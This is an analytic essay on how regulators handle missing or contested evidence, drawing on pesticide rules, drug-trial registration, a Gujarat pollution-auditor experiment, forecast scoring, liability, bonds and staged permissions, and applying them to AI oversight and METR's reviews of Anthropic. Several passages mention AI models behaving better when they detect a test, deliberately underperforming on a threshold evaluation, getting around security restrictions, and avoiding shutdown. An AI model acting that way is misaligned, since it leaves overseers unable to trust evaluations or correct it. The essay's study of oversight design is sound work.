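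### Default values for missing data

When data are missing, chemical regulators assume a cautious figure. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually starts with a dose of a pesticide that did not harm animals. It divides that dose by ten because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. A 1996 law added a third factor of ten to protect children, which the EPA may change only if "reliable data" show that a different margin is safe. If animals tolerate 50 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight, the acceptable dose for people is 0.5 milligrams, or 0.05 with the children's factor.

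A pesticide with missing data can therefore stay on sale, but with a lower permitted exposure. This penalises the manufacturer for the missing data without necessarily ending its business, much as banks pay a charge for risks they cannot model. Needleman, Reigart and colleagues (2005) write in *Benefits and Risks of Pesticide Testing on Humans* that Congress passed the law unanimously, with support from pesticide manufacturers, paediatricians and environmentalists.

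The default also limits what an opponent can gain by raising further doubts about the effects on children. Those doubts would normally lower the permitted dose by a factor of ten at most.

In practice, the EPA has usually set aside the children's factor. *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor* (Naidenko, 2020) reviewed the agency's documents on 59 pesticides and collected earlier counts by Consumers Union, the National Research Council and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Organophosphates, which the table lists separately, are insecticides that attack the nervous system.

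| Count | What it covered | Share with the full tenfold factor |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers Union, 2001 | 82 decisions on organophosphates | 16% |
| National Research Council, 2006 | 59 pesticides | 8% |
| Government Accountability Office, 2013 | Decisions from 1996 to 2012 | 22% |
| Naidenko, 2020 | 41 other pesticides, long-term exposure through food | 7% |
| Naidenko, 2020 | 12 organophosphates | 92% |

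Naidenko, who works for the Environmental Working Group, a campaign group, concludes that the EPA missed an opportunity to protect children. The counts also have an explanation more favourable to the agency. Manufacturers have to submit safety studies, and a default is supposed to be dropped once the data are good enough. In the cases in Naidenko's sample where the EPA kept an extra factor, it mostly cited gaps in the data, such as a missing study or an experiment in which even the lowest dose had harmed the animals.

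We can't determine from the counts how often the EPA was right to drop the factor, but some individual decisions deserve suspicion. In 1998 its scientists recommended the full tenfold factor for tebuconazole, a fungicide that had caused malformations of the nervous system in animals. In 2008 the agency reduced the factor to three, citing an unpublished analysis. In 2015 it proposed the tenfold factor for organophosphates as a group, then reversed this for one of them, chlorpyrifos, in 2017. Developers have an incentive to argue that their data are reliable enough to replace a default, so the rule should at least require those data to be public.

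Good data sometimes show that a default was much too cautious. EFSA's *Scientific Opinion of the Scientific Panel on Plant Protection Products* cites phosphates in food, where evidence of how they act in the body reduced the factor from the usual 100 to 4. Defaults can also be too lenient. Naidenko cites research showing that people's sensitivity can differ by more than a factor of ten, so even the full default does not guarantee an upper bound.

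For AI, the simplest default would be to count every missing test result as a failure. The developer in the earlier example, which lost 20 of its 1,000 results, would then have to report a failure rate of 2% instead of 0%. Defaults are harder to set for dangers nobody has tested for. Toxicologists chose their factors after long experience with other chemicals, but regulators have no comparable experience with AI catastrophes. If they assume that an untested model is dangerous, the default amounts to a ban.

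### Registering tests in advance

Whether data count as reliable depends partly on whether other studies went unreported. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drug companies to register every trial they intend to use to support an application and to specify exactly how they will analyse it. They must later report the results using that method and hand over the raw data. This largely solves Dye's problem, because the regulator knows which trials exist before anyone knows the results.

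*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the trial results the FDA saw with those doctors could read in journals. It covered 74 registered trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of these were published. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they were positive, and three were published as the FDA had judged them.

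A doctor who read every published report would therefore have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when only 51% had. The published results also made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the full set did. Nine of the 11 misleading articles omitted the result that the researchers had planned to treat as the main one. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies, researchers or journal editors were to blame.

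Registration gave the regulator a complete record of the evidence, but no one else had one. Registration also set no limit on how many trials could fail, since the FDA saw all the failed trials and approved all 12 drugs. A bounding rule would need a pass mark for the whole set of registered tests. Otherwise, a developer could keep testing until it had enough successes.

Journals began to require trial registration in 2005, and a 2007 law made it compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results publicly. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, checked 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs by the researchers' updated count. Published results exaggerated the newer drugs' effect about half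 as much as the older drugs'.

Four drugs are a small sample, and lawsuits and bad publicity may have contributed to the improvement. Enforcement was weak, with more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law still uncollected. Six of the 15 negative trials remained unpublished. Two others appeared only in a combined article, which reached a positive result by departing from the registered plan for handling patients who dropped out.

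Registration could bind opponents too, if regulators gave less weight to any unregistered study, whoever ran it. In a study with thousands of comparisons, such as G-TwYST's, registering in advance which ones matter would prevent either side from picking those that suit it afterwards. A fixed pass mark would also stop an opponent from demanding another test each time the developer passes one. The regulator would need a way to reopen a case when a new danger appears, and could use the entry test for that. But the rule constrains developers more, because an opponent who only comments on other people's studies has nothing to register.

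### Common thresholds for AI

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that ordinary risk management sets the acceptable level of risk at the planning stage, before anyone estimates the risk. AI companies, however, each set their own thresholds and can revise them as results come in. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them, though companies could still set stricter ones.

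Their most developed proposal concerns cyberattacks. A model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, with a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts registered beforehand. If its success rate is distinguishable from zero, the developer must strengthen its safeguards. The budget is fixed because models succeed more often with more computing power. In results up to April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI introduced extra safeguards under its own policy, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

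Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero so that the rule doesn't depend on one lucky attempt, but with their statistical method, a single success is enough to meet this condition. The opposite error is more serious. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, and its developer would then escape the requirement. A bounding rule would use the upper end of the interval, which is still about 26% after ten failures and would fall to 1% only after about 300 failures in a row.

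The proposal separates measurements from guesses more carefully. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. They take the current total, about $500 billion a year, from outside research that gives a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. But they chose many of the other inputs themselves, including how much each type of restricted access would reduce the harm, and they call these reduction figures "uncited author priors". They also note that the estimate leaves out AI's usefulness to defenders.

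They therefore base the threshold on the measured success rate, not on the dollar figure. An opponent could dispute every guess in the harm estimate without changing whether a model had crossed the threshold, and a developer could not escape the threshold by making more optimistic guesses. But the threshold covers only what the test measures, and a developer could prepare its model to do badly on that test to stay below the threshold.

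For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues gave no estimate because they found the evidence too thin to support one. This avoids false precision, but a regulator applying a bounding rule would still have to decide whether to permit the model. For AI that automates AI research, they propose measuring the usual pace of progress and checking whether a new model breaks the trend. METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic shows how uncertain such a measurement can be.

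Outsiders can already run the cyberattack test, but nobody has the power to enforce a common threshold. California's law penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, so it cannot penalise a company for breaching a cyber threshold the company never set.

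## Who makes the estimate and what they lose by being wrong

Rules on evidence help less if the people who gather it depend on one side for their income. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor since 1996. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. To keep auditors honest, the state's High Court, which created the system, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator take away an auditor's licence for false reports. Yet by 2009 regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

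### An experiment with pollution auditors

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They studied all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed this kind of audit. For two years, 233 plants chosen at random followed new rules and the other 240 kept the old ones.

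Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. That was less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

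Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than much lower readings would have. The new rules cut such false reports by 80%, or 23 percentage points. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, had made most of the reductions.

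Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They expect each rule's effect to depend on the others. Without repeat readings, a plant could pay an assigned auditor on the side, and if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

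The experiment dealt with understatement by the regulated company. Paying auditors for accuracy could also restrain one who wanted to make a plant look dirty, provided the scheme penalised overstatement as well as understatement. Whoever runs the pool, the auditor list and the repeat visits could still corrupt the system. Plants also knew the audit dates in advance and could run more cleanly on those days, much as an AI model may behave better when it detects a test.

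Repeat readings worked in Gujarat because a second person could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet a week or two later. A second team can likewise rerun an AI developer's tests or recount its incidents, but it cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe.

### The terms for AI reviewers

AI developers still choose their own reviewers. The terms of review have improved since METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, when it had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warned against describing those tests as audits.

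By 2026 METR could publish, but Anthropic could veto the whole text of METR's October review of its misalignment argument or redact any part of it. Readers know this only because the reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, disclosed it. They reported that Anthropic used neither right and that its comments changed none of their conclusions.

METR set out its approach to such reviews on October 14. It could disclose in its two November publications whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This partly solves Dye's problem, because readers at least know whether a developer is withholding evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

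The next day, October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

METR is funded by donations, not by the companies it reviews. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for these assessments, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

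Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

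| Review | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | METR's donors | Too little for an audit | Complete, under a confidentiality agreement |
| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | METR's donors | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR on automated research, November 2026 | METR's donors | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information, and did |
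| Accenture, announced September 2026 | Anthropic | As much as an employee | No agreed standard yet |

The Accenture arrangement resembles the one that failed in Gujarat because the company under review chooses and pays the reviewer. Anthropic concedes the problem with payment and would prefer pooled or government funding, but says neither exists yet. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic's payments are probably a small part of Accenture's revenue, and Accenture has a reputation with other clients to protect, so the conflict of interest may be milder than it was for a small audit firm in Surat.

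Some critics don't trust METR either. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges objects that an accountant would have to decline to audit someone they had dated or lived with.

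METR's record counts against the suspicion that these ties have silenced it. It published its judgment that Anthropic's February report did not support its own conclusion, and Anthropic later gave it more access. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But the objection about access still stands, because a reviewer whom a company can dismiss may become more cautious when a finding would badly hurt the company, and no finding so far has forced Anthropic to halt.

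A reviewer who works for several developers has less to lose by offending one of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk from AI agents inside their own companies. A regulator could go further and assign reviewers at random, as in Gujarat, but so few organisations are qualified that this would change little at present.

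These arrangements mainly address the problem of developers understating risk. A reviewer could overstate it if its donors fear AI and want to hear that it is dangerous. There is no sign of this at METR, which agreed with Anthropic that the risks were low.

Cotra thinks talk of auditing is premature and wants the evidence made public, so that researchers can develop standards instead of relying on a reviewer's private judgment. Publishing the evidence would give both sides less room to act strategically, but it conflicts with the redactions developers demand to protect their trade secrets.

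### Scoring a forecast

Paying a reviewer for accuracy requires a way to measure it. The regulator can check a pollution reading by comparing two numbers, but to judge a probability it needs a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty designed so that forecasters expect to lose least by stating what they believe.

The best-known scoring rule is the Brier score. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a developer believes there is a 20% chance that one of its models will get around a security restriction next week.

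| Stated probability | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it does not | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1825 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The expected penalty in the last column weights the two outcomes by 20% and 80%. In general, if the forecaster believes *q* and states *p*, it is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster cannot change the first part. The second part is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so reporting anything other than the honest figure increases the expected penalty. This holds both for a developer who says 5% and for an opponent who says 50%, if those are not the figures they believe.

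The penalty must still outweigh what the developer would gain by giving a false figure. Suppose the developer will receive a licence worth $1 million if it states 10% or less. If its honest estimate is 20%, stating 10% raises its expected penalty by only 0.01 points, so the regulator would have to charge more than $100 million per point to make honesty more profitable.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes does little to deter a developer from understating the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a developer believes that the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 but claims 1 in 10,000. If that belief is correct, no catastrophe happens in 999 years out of 1,000, and in those years the false figure gets a better score than the honest one would have. Under the Brier score, the lie raises the expected penalty by 0.00000081 a year, which is $810 if each point is worth $1 billion. Other scoring rules punish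 extreme errors more heavily, but that heavier penalty also applies only after a catastrophe, when there may be nobody left to collect it.

Scoring therefore has to use events that happen often. Suppose the developer forecasts 200 possible security incidents in a year and gives each a 5% chance when the true chance is 20%. Its forecasts imply about ten incidents, but about 40 will occur. If the incidents are independent, the chance that its forecasts score as well as honest ones is below 1%. Bank supervisors already use a cruder test, counting the days when a bank's trading losses exceed its forecast.

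Whoever chooses the questions can bias the test. A developer would pick events it can easily predict or define an "incident" narrowly, and an opponent would want questions that sound alarming whatever the answer. A developer might also train away the visible incidents without removing their cause, so that the model scores well but is still dangerous. The assessment METR recommends includes checking whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

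A good score on small incidents also gives little evidence of how likely a small incident is to turn into a catastrophe. It would justify more trust in the developer's forecasts of the early steps, but the developer would still be guessing at the probability of the last one.

### Liability, insurance and bonds

Courts can give developers a larger stake by making them pay for the harm they cause. A company that expects to pay has a reason to find out how dangerous its product is, whatever it tells the regulator. But it cannot lose more than it owns. If a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $1 billion but the developer's expected loss is at most $10 million, so it has a financial reason to care about only 1% of the danger. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this weakness in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem".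 Liability can also punish companies for writing down their doubts, as the lawsuit of November 2026 may do.

An insurance requirement brings in another party with money at stake. An insurer that underestimates the risk pays for the accidents, and one that overestimates it loses customers to its competitors, so insurers have reason to resist both kinds of gaming. Michigan used to pay for cleaning up leaks from petrol stations' underground tanks out of a state fund. After it ended the fund, station owners turned to private insurers, whose prices depended on the condition of the tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in 2011 that costly leaks fell by more than 20% after the change.

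Insurers could set those prices because tanks leak often. In the 1950s they would insure a nuclear reactor for only $60 million. Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which promised up to $500 million more from the government and capped the industry's liability. The industry now has about $16 billion available for an accident. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, or roughly $190 billion.

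The Price-Anderson Act shows how an industry can capture a system of mandatory insurance by persuading legislators to cap its liability. Opponents of an activity can also exploit the system, because they can stop the activity by frightening a few insurers, who do not have to give reasons or hold hearings.

With a bond, the developer puts up the money in advance and gets it back if no harm occurs. The bond would have to be cash or an outside guarantee, not the developer's own promise. American coal companies must post a bond before they start a surface mine, to pay for restoring the land, but some states accepted a company's own promise instead. Three of the largest companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these promises outstanding.

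Opponents can post bonds as well. American courts normally require anyone who wants a temporary injunction to provide security, which compensates the other side if the injunction turns out to be wrong. A large bond would discourage invented doubts, but it would also shut out challengers who are right and can't afford it. Judges have therefore often waived the requirement for environmental groups or set a token sum. In a 1975 dispute over expanding San Francisco's airport, the Ninth Circuit reduced a bond of $4.5 million to $1,000. So challengers under American environmental law have risked little money by being wrong.

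### Paying opponents to make estimates

A regulator could give challengers something to lose by paying a few of them to examine the developer's case. In return, they would have to publish their own estimate of the risk, with a range, and name an early sign that should appear if they are right.

In the invented example, an opponent proposes a chain of events that would raise the risk to 5 in 1,000. As a funded challenger, the opponent would also have to state how likely the first event in the chain is to appear in a test. If the opponent says 60% and the event doesn't appear in any of several tests, the opponent's score falls, and so does their chance of another grant. If the event keeps appearing after the developer has estimated its probability at 1%, the developer's other figures lose credibility.

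Parts of this scheme exist. California's utilities commission has long paid consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to its decisions, with money from the utilities' customers. Congress gave Nevada money to scrutinise the Yucca Mountain project. But Nevada did not have to offer its own estimate of the radiation dose in return, so it could attack the Department of Energy's figure without having to defend one of its own.

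Whoever selects the challengers has great influence. A regulator close to the industry could fund only mild critics, developers could set up friendly groups to apply, and a group that depends on grants may not want the dispute to end. The evidence that paying for accuracy works comes from an experiment with auditors, and there seems to be no comparable experiment with challengers.

Some honest challengers will also be unable to give a number. A scientist may have good reason to think a safety argument is flawed without knowing how large the risk is. A regulator should still hear such an objection, and could apply its standard flaw rate instead of demanding a probability the scientist would have to invent.

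### Experiments that both sides design

The two sides can also agree on a test in advance, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. Each side writes down what it expects and what result would change its mind, and a neutral team runs the test. A developer then cannot choose an easy test, and an opponent has fewer grounds to object to the design after seeing the result. In G-TwYST, for example, the two sides could have settled Meunier's complaint about the control feed before anyone bought the feed.

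Such agreements do not guarantee that anyone will concede. In 2025 a group of neuroscientists published a joint test of two leading theories of consciousness. Supporters of each theory had committed to predictions beforehand. The results, from 256 people, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but the supporters mostly kept their theories. Other researchers did learn which predictions had failed, and the supporters might not have told them.

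The closest attempt for AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After weeks of discussion, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the typical sceptic at 0.12%. The participants identified near-term questions whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the most useful was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But even the best question would have closed only a small part of the gap. Much of the disagreement was about the longer term and how the world generally works, which a short experiment cannot settle.

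Either side can also capture the process by taking part in bad faith. An opponent who wants delay can negotiate the design for years, and so can a company under a proof-of-harm rule. A regulator would need to set a deadline and impose its own design if the parties miss it. It should also check that the critics taking part represent the real opposition, because a developer would rather work with the mildest ones.

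### Permission in stages

A regulator can allow an activity on a small scale instead of banning it or licensing it in full. It can limit how much harm the activity can do and raise the limit as evidence arrives. If the evidence does not arrive by a set date, the permission ends. This prevents opponents from blocking the first small step just because nobody has taken it before, and it requires developers to do the research before they expand.

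Under the 3/*n* rule, such a scheme could double total use at each stage. Suppose the regulator can tolerate up to three minor accidents per stage. After 1,000 uses without an accident, the upper bound on the accident rate is 3 in 1,000, so 1,000 more uses should cause at most about three. If those also pass without an accident, the regulator can allow another 2,000, and then, if there are still none, 4,000.

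The rule for what happens when a permission expires matters as much as the expiry date. The EU approved MON810 maize for cultivation in 1998. Monsanto applied for renewal in 2007, and farmers have been able to keep planting the maize because the old approval remains valid until the authorities decide. Delay therefore helps the developer of MON810, though it hurt the developer of 1507 maize, which was waiting for a first approval. If permission lapsed whenever the regulator was slow, opponents would gain from delay instead. A fairer rule would end the permission if the developer missed its deadline for evidence, and extend it for a limited time if the regulator missed its own deadline.

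American drug regulation shows how hard it is to withdraw a permission that does not expire. The FDA can approve a drug early, based on promising evidence, and require a further trial to confirm the benefit. It approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. The confirming trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. Congress sped up such withdrawals in late 2022 and let the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before approval.

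For AI, a regulator could first limit the number of users, restrict access to the internet, or cap how many copies of a model run at once. Each limit would contain some kinds of harm, but none would help after a developer has published a model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies. Even a small first stage may be unsafe, because some of the worst scenarios begin inside the developer's own company, before any customer has used the model.

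A clean record at one stage also justifies fewer further uses when the possible harm is a catastrophe. If the regulator accepts at most 0.001 expected catastrophes per stage, rather than three minor accidents, 1,000 uses without a catastrophe justify only a third of a further use.
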